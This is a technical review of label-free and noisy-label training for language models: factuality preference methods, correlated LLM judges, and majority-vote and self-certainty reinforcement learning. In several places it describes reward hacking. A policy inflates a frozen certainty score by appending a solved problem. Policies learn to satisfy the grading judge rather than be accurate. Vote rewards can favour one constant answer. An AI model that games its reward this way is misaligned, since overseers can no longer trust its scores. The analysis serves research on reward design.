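The annotator is a seven-billion-parameter model from *ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024). It takes the question, one sentence of the answer and a reference document. It first decides whether the sentence contains a checkable fact, then extracts the relevant passages from the document and decides whether they support the sentence, contradict it or leave it unverifiable. According to *HalluLens* (2025), the documents come from sources including Wikipedia, Baidu Baike and the Encyclopedia Britannica. The signal is therefore reference-based, and a true sentence that goes beyond the document counts as an error.

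The annotator learned mostly from its own labels. It started with about 12,000 sentences that people had helped to label. It then labelled new sentences several times each, took the most common label and trained on the results, eventually expanding the dataset to about 822,000 sentences. On held-out sentences, it chose the right category 89.55 percent of the time, compared with 86.97 percent for GPT-4. The true accuracy is less certain because GPT-4 drafted the test labels and the people who checked them tended to leave them unchanged.

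Masking needs more accurate labels than ranking does, because label errors that affect both answers equally don't change their order. With a mask, each wrong label either keeps a misleading sentence in the loss or removes a useful one.

### Results in and out of domain

The first test set, ANAH, had 177 questions on topics that weren't in the training data. The second test used 183 biographies, a type of task that wasn't in the training data either.

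| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ANAH: acceptable sentences (%) | ANAH: FActScore | Biographies: FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.19 | 19.43 | 30.29 | 16.83 | 31.57 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by FActScore | 56.83 | 22.67 | 37.97 | 15.93 | 23.97 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by the annotator | 68.44 | 23.43 | – | – | – |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53 | 25.56 | 39.39 | 12.16 | 15.24 |

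The bottom two rows use the same annotator and differ only in the mask, which added 9.1 points by the annotator's count but only 2.1 by FActScore. Switching from FActScore to the annotator for ranking added 11.6 points by the annotator's count but only 0.8 by FActScore. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that using one annotator for both training and grading risks reward hacking. They added FActScore as a check, and it confirms the direction of the gains.

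Part of the discrepancy may come from sentences without any facts, which the annotator counts as acceptable. In one example from the paper, the original model is asked what a hei-tiki is and explains that it is a Māori pendant carved from greenstone. The Mask-DPO answer leaves out the material, repeats several times that the pendant matters in Māori culture, and ends with a hope that the explanation helps. Across the ANAH questions, the number of acceptable sentences rose from 461 to 548, but the number of correct claims per answer, as measured by FActScore, did not rise (5.95 before, 5.90 after).

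On biographies, Mask-DPO halved the number of wrong claims but also removed more than a quarter of the correct ones. Its precision was only 1.4 points higher than DPO on FActScore pairs, and it gave 24 percent fewer correct claims. The biography test has no result for the annotator's pairs without a mask, so we can't tell whether the mask helps outside the training domain. Mask-DPO also lowered accuracy on the MATH competition problems from 52.7 to 47.7 percent, but raised it by 1.3 points on the easier GSM8K problems.

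In FLAME, preferring answers written with retrieved facts made a model less accurate. Gu and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave Llama the reference document for writing the preferred answers but not the rejected ones. After training, the share of acceptable sentences was 39.4 percent, almost 10 points below the untrained model, and the answers contained more than twice as many sentences in total. Pairs written by another model, InternLM2-7B, raised the share only to 59.4 percent. Removing false sentences therefore doesn't offset the harm from training on preferred answers that the policy would not have written itself.

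More varied topics helped more than extra questions on the same topics. With a third of the data, one question on each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0 percent, and three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0 percent.

### F-DPO: correcting the order of existing pairs

Many developers already have preference pairs that people or models labeled for general quality. In some, the preferred answer is fluent but false, so the label is wrong as a guide to truth, and masking individual sentences doesn't correct it.

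Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, work out what such errors do to DPO. Let $\eta$ be the probability that a correct label would favour answer A over answer B. If labels that should favour A are wrong with probability $\varepsilon_0$, and labels that should favour B with probability $\varepsilon_1$, the observed labels favour A with probability

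$$q = (1-\varepsilon_0)\,\eta + \varepsilon_1\,(1-\eta),$$

and DPO learns a reward difference of $\log \frac{q}{1-q}$ instead of $\log \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. With $\eta = 0.9$ and 20 percent errors in both directions, the difference shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05 but still favours A. If B is a polished falsehood, the errors may be lopsided. With $\varepsilon_0 = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon_1 = 0.1$, $q$ is 0.46 and the policy learns to prefer B. Other researchers have tried softening the labels, giving doubtful pairs less weight, or detecting wrong labels from how surprising the model finds each answer.

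*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler correction, swapping the two answers in a pair whenever the preferred one is false and the rejected one is true. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer in about 80,000 existing pairs from the Skywork collection as factual ($h = 0$) or not ($h = 1$). A language model also rewrote correct answers to include two or three deliberate errors. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 had only a factual preferred answer, 15,000 had two factual answers, and 10,000 had none.

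Their method, F-DPO, also adds a margin to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m - \lambda\,\Delta h\,]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the two log-ratios, as in ordinary DPO, and $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the labels of the preferred and rejected answers. After the swaps, $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual and 0 otherwise, so the margin affects only pairs that differ in factuality.

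The researchers set $\lambda$ to a very large value, 100. With $\beta = 0.1$, for instance, the push from ordinary DPO has almost vanished by $m = 50$, where the slope is about 1 percent of its starting value. The push from F-DPO is still nearly at full strength there and falls to half only at $m = 100$. The F-DPO loss therefore does much less to keep the policy close to the starting model on these pairs.

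The table shows the hallucination rate, meaning the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. The first three columns are for held-out prompts from the researchers' own dataset, and the others are for AlpacaEval.

| Model | Own test set: before | DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
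| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

On the researchers' own test set, ordinary DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO lowered it in six, most of all in Qwen3-8B, but Gemma-2-2B still did worse than before training. The margin lowered the rate more than the swaps did. For Qwen3-8B, swapping alone reduced DPO's rate from 30.2 to 28.0 percent, the margin alone reduced it to 15.0, and both together reduced it to 8.4.

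The 10,000 pairs with two false answers still train the model to prefer one falsehood to another. Removing them lowered the rate in two of five models and raised it in three.

### A judge without evidence

GPT-4o-mini labels answers using a prompt that includes the question, the answer and an instruction to reject anything unsupported or unverifiable. The prompt includes no document to check against, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. The signal is therefore reference-free, although it comes from a different model than the policy. Labels for the planted errors are somewhat more reliable because they don't depend only on the judge detecting those errors.

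The same model, GPT-4o-mini, then graded the results, again without evidence and with a more lenient prompt, so any myth it accepts can pass both the labelling and the grading. The fall from 42.4 to 8.4 percent therefore shows mainly that Qwen3-8B learned to give answers that GPT-4o-mini accepts. Chaduvula and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human ratings on a sample of answers and found a correlation of 0.8. This suggests that the scores are reasonably reliable on average, but training could still increase the errors that the judge misses.

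The factuality score also measures things other than truth. When a user asked for help breaking into encrypted communications, the model trained with ordinary DPO complied and scored 1, with the explanation that its answer promoted illegal acts. The F-DPO model refused and scored 9. Some of the improvement on the researchers' test set may therefore come from safer answers.

AlpacaEval showed little sign of the large gains, even with the same judge. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 1.7 to 3.0 percent. With 805 prompts and rates this low, most of the differences could be chance, but none was close to a fivefold reduction.

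The best evidence for F-DPO is the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, which is scored against a fixed answer key rather than by GPT-4o-mini. After F-DPO, Qwen2.5-14B answered 58.5 percent of 500 questions correctly, compared with 50.0 percent before training and 47.2 percent after ordinary DPO. But this result covers only one model, and choosing a true option is easier than writing a long answer without errors.

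### Keeping only pairs on which two metrics agree

A summary can always be checked against its source document, but automatic metrics often misjudge whether it is faithful. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) combines two metrics that need little compute and keeps only the pairs that both rank in the same order. The first, SBERTScore, matches each sentence of the summary with the most similar sentence in the source. The second, SummaC, uses a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another.

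They also made the two summaries in each pair very similar, for instance by taking a model's two most likely outputs. This reduces the noise within an answer without masking. If two summaries differ in only one number, their shared text largely cancels out in the DPO loss and training concentrates on the number. BART, an older summarisation model, scored 86.6 on news articles when trained on pairs with a similarity of 0.94, and 72.0 when the similarity was 0.35.

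Those scores are from AlignScore, a third metric that estimates how well the source supports a summary. The table gives AlignScore for models trained on pairs of their two most likely outputs, with and without the agreement filter. XSUM contains news articles and TL;DR contains Reddit posts.

| Dataset and model | Pairs dropped (%) | Before | Both metrics, no filter | Both metrics, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
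| **XSUM** | | | | |
| BART | 28.6 | 61.9 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-J | 31.8 | 59.7 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.3 | 86.1 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 83.0 |
| **TL;DR** | | | | |
| BART | 29.8 | 84.9 | 94.7 | 94.1 |
| GPT-J | 27.3 | 89.6 | 95.6 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.4 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28.9 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.9 |

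The filter kept between 63 and 73 percent of the pairs. Training helped every model, though the newer ones had less room to improve. Filtering helped less consistently. Across two ways of making the pairs, it raised the score in 11 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in 5, four of them on TL;DR. AlignScore and SummaC both use models that judge whether one text supports another, so some of the measured gain could come from errors the two metrics share.

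The filter probably removes many of the most instructive pairs. Suppose one summary says that a company will close a factory and the other says that it will not. The two sentences are very similar, so SBERTScore may rank the false one higher while SummaC ranks the true one higher. The filter then drops the pair, and the policy isn't trained on that distinction. Ye and colleagues counted the disagreements but didn't determine which metric was right in each.

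Training also reduced detail. GPT-4o-mini compared the overall quality of the trained and starting models' summaries of 500 documents per dataset. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, it preferred the trained model's summaries in only 39 to 51 percent of cases, and in less than half for seven of the eight. In its explanations, it mostly mentioned that the starting model's summaries had more detail, some of which the researchers consider unnecessary.

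### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between two metrics makes a label more reliable only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each metric orders a share $e$ of the pairs wrongly, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, both are wrong on a share

$$e^2 + \rho\, e\,(1-e)$$

of the pairs, and they disagree on a share $2e(1-e)(1-\rho)$. The table works through three invented cases.

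| Accuracy of each metric | Correlation of errors | Pairs kept | Correct among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 80% | 0.5 | 84% | 86% |
| 70% | 0.24 | 68% | 79% |

With independent errors, the filter raises accuracy from 80 to 94 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, it keeps more pairs, but their labels are less accurate. The first and last rows keep the same share of pairs, but their labels differ greatly in accuracy. The share kept in the summarisation study, 63 to 73 percent, therefore doesn't show how accurate the remaining labels were.

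SBERTScore and SummaC work on different principles, which should make their errors more independent. But both compare single sentences, so a summary sentence that correctly combines facts from two parts of an article could get a low score from both.

Language models used as judges share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on preference pairs with trusted labels. Ten judges built from five open models had an average error correlation of 0.21. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

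$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\rho},$$

which gives about 3.5 for these ten. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth 2.18 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, where independent errors would have produced almost no such cases.

More accurate judges weren't more independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs, but their errors had a 0.56 correlation, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Three such judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.88 to 3.83, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. A panel of just the three judges from different companies was still more accurate, at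 93.3 percent.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure the errors judges share and to choose a voting rule. They also designed filters that give less weight to agreement between judges with similar errors, but on eight factuality datasets their selection procedure chose plain majority voting every time. The procedure used 100 human-labelled examples from each dataset, so checking an automatic filter this way still requires some human labels.

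## Mathematics without answer keys: votes and certainty as the signal

Judges that tend to make the same errors provide less information than the same number of independent judges, and the same is true of repeated samples from one model. If a model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts at a problem, its most common answer is wrong. Mathematics is a good place to measure how much this matters because benchmark problems have known final answers, which researchers can leave out of training and use afterwards to check the labels the model produced.

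### Pairs from a vote

In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (ScPO), Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs from a majority vote. The policy, which starts as the base version of Llama-3-8B, writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program extracts their final answers. A solution's vote count $V(y)$ is the number of solutions that end in the same answer. The preferred solution in each pair has the most common answer, and the rejected one has the least common. ScPO drops a problem if fewer than half of its solutions share the most common answer.

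The loss gives each pair a weight and adds a second term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ScPO}} = -\,w\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big) - \frac{w}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x), \qquad w = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of solutions and $|y_w|$ is the length of the preferred one in tokens. If five solutions give the answer 42, two give 36 and one gives 40, the weight is $(5-1)/8 = 0.5$. The second term directly raises the probability of the preferred solution, which DPO alone can lower.

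In the second round, the trained model writes and votes on new solutions, and it becomes the starting model in the loss. To get more training data, Prasad and colleagues had the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B write new problems without answers and kept those on which the vote had a clear winner. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved with a single answer after two rounds.

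| Source of the training labels | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2 | 14.5 |
| Separate reward model | 50.1 | 18.1 |
| Votes, with supervised fine-tuning only | 56.7 | 17.0 |
| Votes, with preference pairs (ScPO) | 63.9 | 19.7 |
| Known answers | 64.3 | 20.3 |
| Known answers and votes | 66.6 | 20.5 |

On both tests, models trained on pairs chosen by vote scored within a point of models trained on pairs chosen using known answers. But Prasad and colleagues still used about 800 problems with known answers from each dataset to tune the settings and choose when to stop training. Later experiments suggest that whether this kind of training helps at all can depend on when it stops.

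Raising the vote threshold makes the preference pairs more reliable but leaves fewer of them. On MATH, with a threshold of 10 percent of the votes, preferred solutions were correct 18 percentage points more often than rejected ones. At 70 percent, the difference was 68 points, but the number of pairs fell from 6,700 to 700. The trained model did best with a threshold of 50 percent, solving 17.4 percent of the problems after one round. With the strictest threshold it solved 14.8 percent, hardly more than before training. Giving all pairs the same weight lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 points.

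At the 50 percent threshold, only about 600 of the 6,700 original MATH training problems gave a usable pair in the first round, compared with 2,700 when the known answers were used. Voting therefore provides labels mostly for problems on which the model is already fairly reliable. The same limit appeared on the ZebraLogic logic puzzles, where ScPO raised the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B from 11.6 to 18.1 percent, slightly above the much larger Llama-3-70B. The trained 8B model solved 58.2 percent of the easy puzzles, up from 40.0, but only 2.5 percent of the hard ones, up from 0.4.

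Part of the gain comes from the model learning to reach with a single answer the accuracy it previously needed a vote to reach. On MATH, the trained model was right 19.7 percent of the time with one answer, only slightly better than the 18.2 percent the untrained model reached by voting among eight. The gap was larger on GSM8K, where the trained model scored 63.9 percent and the untrained model's vote scored 51.8 percent in one of the paper's tables and 58.8 percent in another. Voting among the trained model's answers was most accurate after the first round of training and slightly less accurate after the second, because the answers had become more alike. A third round added less than a point to single-answer accuracy.

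### Votes as a live reward

In 2025, several groups replaced fixed pairs with on-policy reinforcement learning. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the vote itself as the reward:

$$r(y) = \mathbb{I}[\text{ans}(y) = \hat{a}], \qquad \hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[\text{ans}(y_j) = a]$$

In each round, the policy writes 64 solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes $\hat{a}$. It then trains on 32 of these solutions with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which converts each reward into an advantage:

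$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If 24 of the 32 solutions give the answer that won the vote, those 24 each get an advantage of 0.58 and the other eight each get −1.73. Like DPO, GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, but it compares a whole group at once. If all the solutions agree, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no signal.

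In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model trains on the test questions without their answers. The table gives average accuracy before and after this training. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
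| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored close to a version trained on the same questions with their answers. On AMC, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended with accuracy more than 20 points higher than its own vote had achieved before training. Training on one benchmark also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on the others, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

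### Why wrong votes may do little harm

When training on AIME 2024 began, the vote picked the correct answer for only 37 percent of the problems, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". A wrong answer correctly gets a reward of zero whenever it differs from the most common answer, even if that answer is also wrong. The most common answer made up only 16.6 percent of the model's answers before training, so most wrong answers differed from it.

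Rewards from a majority vote can be correct for most solutions and still push training in the wrong direction. Suppose that of 64 solutions, 10 end in the wrong answer 27, 4 end in the right answer 33, and 50 are scattered over many other wrong answers. The vote picks 27, so the only solutions with a reward of 1 are wrong. The rewards are still correct for the 50 scattered solutions, or 78 percent of the total. As a verifier, this vote accepts 10 of the 60 wrong solutions and rejects all the right ones. In the earlier notation for a verifier's error rates, $a = 0.17$ and $b = 1$, so $1-a-b = -0.17$, and training on this problem favors wrong solutions over right ones.

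On a problem where the vote is right, $1-a-b = 1$. If 37 percent of the votes are right and the rest resemble the example, the average over all problems is about 0.27. The right votes can then outweigh the wrong ones, provided that what the model learns on one problem carries over to others. But if 50 of the 60 wrong solutions give the answer 27, the average falls to about −0.15. Votes are a safer signal when a model's mistakes are scattered, as they often are with numerical answers, than when it keeps making the same mistake. Multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong options, so wrong solutions are more likely to agree, which may be one reason that GPQA scores changed so little.

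### Certainty without a vote

A vote needs final answers that a program can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, avoided this with Intuitor, a method that also uses GRPO but rewards the model's certainty about each token of its solution:

$$\text{self-certainty}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \text{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{j \in V} \log\big(|V|\,\pi_\theta(j \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

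$V$ is the model's vocabulary, and $U$ is the distribution that gives every token in $V$ the same probability. The KL divergence measures how far the model's prediction is from $U$. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a certainty of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The calculation doesn't involve comparing the solution with anything else, including other samples.

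Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with seven solutions per problem. The last two columns of the table show results on tests of writing programs and predicting a program's output.

| Reward for Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Known answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
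| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, training on votes worked about as well as training on known answers. Training on self-certainty scored two or three points lower there but clearly higher on code, even though the training problems contained no code. The researchers noticed that the model trained on self-certainty wrote longer solutions and often reasoned in ordinary language before writing code.

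Most of the mathematical gain came early. After ten updates, or at most 1,280 problems, the certainty-trained model scored 81.1 percent on GSM8K and 61.8 percent on MATH-500, slightly above its final scores. At the same point, the model trained on known answers scored 75.8 and 59.6 percent.

Results also depend on which copy of the model measures certainty. When a frozen copy of the base model scored the solutions, the policy learned to exploit the score after about 100 updates. It raised its average certainty by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when Zhao and colleagues used the current policy to score its own solutions. They concluded that scoring with the current policy prevents reward hacking, but longer experiments by other groups don't support so general a claim.

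### How training sharpens a preference

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the early gains and part of the later failures. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They start from the same result as DPO, that the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose that a share $p$ of the solutions end in the majority answer, and that these solutions earn a reward of 1 and all others 0. The new share is then

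$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The table shows this for $\beta = 1$ and an invented problem whose two most common answers start with shares of 0.40 and 0.30.

| Round | Most common answer | Second most common answer |
|---|---|---|
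| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The calculation is the same whichever answer is correct. The model's accuracy on this problem rises from 40 to 93 percent if the first answer is right, but falls from 30 to 3 percent if the second is. Real training takes a small step towards the best policy in each round, so the change is slower but in the same direction.

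He et al. prove that if the majority answer keeps its majority throughout training and every update raises its share, the policy eventually always gives that answer. They extend the argument to rewards for certainty, which also make likely outputs more likely. To test this, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH problems, with higher rewards for solutions to which the model assigned higher probability. Training corrected the model's most likely answer on two problems and made it wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer that was already most likely, whether or not it was correct.

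The assumption that the majority answer stays the same does not always hold over a whole dataset. If it did, a model could never become more accurate than its initial vote, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B beat its initial vote on AMC by more than 20 points. The majority answer must have changed on some problems, probably because the same network was also learning from others. The theorem does not cover such effects between problems because it treats each one in isolation.

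### Rise and fall

He et al. next trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with votes and once with known answers. They tested both models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging accuracy over 32 solutions to each problem. Early in training, the model trained with votes matched or beat the other on all three tests. Later, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy declined.

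They then compared five rewards (the majority vote and four measures of certainty) to see whether better settings would prevent the decline. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of solutions per problem and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nearly every combination ended in decline. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

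The rewards failed in different ways. Accuracy declined slowly when the reward was based on votes or self-certainty. Rewarding the total probability of a solution produced very short answers, since every additional token makes a text less probable. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetition, because a model can predict repeated text with high confidence.

Sharpening on individual problems can't fully explain the most severe failures. If the correct answer to a problem has the majority at the start, sharpening should only strengthen it. But in some runs, fewer than 1 percent of the rewards were correct by the end, so the vote must have been wrong on nearly every problem, including those where it had been right before. The policy must have learned something that affected its answers across problems. The reward allows this, because a policy that gave the same number for every problem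 would win every vote.

The timing of the collapse depends more on the model than on the settings. With votes as the reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by update 200 and the Llama-3.1-8B base model by update 40. A version of Llama with supervised fine-tuning lasted longer. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had been trained on a stronger reasoning model's solutions, more than 80 percent of the rewards stayed correct throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with known answers.

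He and colleagues therefore propose using the moment of collapse as a quick test for choosing a base model. They estimate that the test would take 1.2 billion tokens for the seven models, compared with 6.7 billion for training them all with known answers. Measuring collapse requires an answer key, because they define it as the point where fewer than 1 percent of the rewards are correct, yet they describe the test as free of known answers.

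Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found an even faster decline in an earlier study, *No Free Lunch*. They trained three Qwen base models with self-certainty and two entropy rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then fell, sometimes below its starting level, but Qwen2.5-Math, which had been trained on much more mathematics, kept improving. Instruction-tuned models gained little or got worse.

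Zhang and colleagues' setup for Qwen2.5-3B was nearly the same as Intuitor's, with the same training problems, the same number of problems per update and the same penalty for moving away from the starting model. It is unclear why training was stable for Zhao and colleagues but not for Zhang and colleagues. A difference in learning rate or in when each group stopped training could explain it.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to entropy, the spread of the model's predictions. A base model has high entropy and its answers show too much hesitation, so a reward for certainty helps at first. Later the reward suppresses words such as "but" and "wait", which models often use when they begin to reconsider a step. In Qwen3-1.7B's answers, the frequency of such words fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates. To test the role of entropy, the researchers blended the weights of a base model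 with those of its instruction-tuned version. Blends with up to 15 percent of the tuned weights still improved in training, but a blend with 20 percent, which started with lower entropy, hardly improved.

He et al. doubt that entropy can predict the outcome. In their runs, base models started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned versions but collapsed sooner. The two studies trained on different data and mostly with different rewards, so the results don't directly contradict each other. High entropy may leave more room for an early gain without preventing a later collapse.

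### Small datasets and wrong labels

The number of training problems also affected whether the model collapsed. He and colleagues drew subsets of between 32 and 16,384 problems from the same collection and trained on each for 600 updates, with votes as the reward. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with different random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 and always did with 512.

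They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing how it behaves elsewhere. With 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 after 600 updates, and with 512 problems it was about twice as high. This fits the explanation, but a twofold difference on the training problems is modest evidence that memorisation accounts for such different outcomes.

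It also helps explain why TTRL was stable. AIME 2024 contains only 30 problems, and when He and colleagues trained on a similarly small set, the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy improved without a collapse. MATH-500 is close to the size at which He and colleagues' training failed, but Zuo and colleagues made only 10 passes through it, while He and colleagues' 600 updates on 512 problems amount to more than 37 passes.

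In a further experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on labels that were almost all wrong. They picked 32 problems on which the untrained model's vote was wrong even though the top answer had more than 40 percent of the votes. After 100 updates, none of the votes used in training was right, and the model's answers were converging on the mistakes. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still went up. In a smaller test, they trained on six problems one at a time. The solution with the highest reward was usually wrong, but the model learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

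These results are consistent with Zuo and colleagues' claim that training can help despite wrong votes, but "Lucky Hits" can't be the main reason here. When most solutions agree on the same mistake, most of the rewards are wrong too, so the model did not learn from these 32 problems which answers were correct.

### How much of the gain is mathematics?

A model can learn how to present an answer even from a wrong solution. Zhang and colleagues counted right answers on MATH-500 separately from answers in the required format. The table shows their counts for Qwen2.5-3B.

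| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

An ordinary test that requires the right format would show a gain of 28 problems after 20 updates, even though the total number of right answers fell by two. After 40 updates, almost every answer was still in the required format, but the model had lost 30 right answers, so its score on such a test was back where it started. The paper gives 235 as the final total of right answers, but its detailed counts add up to 261 right and 235 wrong, so it appears to have swapped the two totals.

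Results from the other groups support this. Before TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9 percent of the easiest problems in MATH-500 but 36.3 percent of those of medium difficulty. Afterwards it solved 71.2 percent of the easiest, and its average answer to them fell from 2,339 to 624 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. Because the model initially did worse on easy problems than on harder ones, it was probably failing many of the easy ones for reasons other than mathematics, such as rambling until it reached the limit.

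Qwen2.5-1.5B is an extreme case. Before training, it responded to Intuitor's chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2 percent on GSM8K. Training with self-certainty raised its score to 71.1 percent, and training with known answers raised it to 74.7 percent. Learning to respond in a usable way must account for a large part of both gains. The objection therefore applies to training with known answers too, and the two signals may produce similar scores partly because either can teach the format.

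Learning the answer format is unlikely to explain the gains of models that already knew how to present an answer. TTRL raised the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning, from 51.7 to 69.2 percent. But sharpening could produce such a gain without any new mathematical ability. If the right answer to a test problem already wins the vote, training on that problem teaches the model to give that answer every time.

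Test contamination could also contribute. The MATH and AIME 2024 problems were public before Qwen2.5 was released, so the model may have seen some of them, with their solutions, in pretraining. If it had partly memorised an answer, sharpening would make that answer more likely. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 36.7 points from TTRL and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 15.1. Contamination could explain Qwen's larger gain, but so could its specialised mathematical training and its problems with format. He et al. also found early gains from votes on AIME 2025, a newer test that is less likely to be in the pretraining data. Contamination therefore probably isn't the only cause, although none of these experiments measures how much it contributes.

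### Proposed remedies

Several papers from 2026 try to make the vote safer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the information that a vote discards. A losing answer with 30 percent of the votes gets the same reward of zero as one with a single vote, but the paper notes that the correct answer to a hard problem is often among the losing answers. *SelectTTRL* (2026) keeps the same reward and trains only on a selected subset of the problems.

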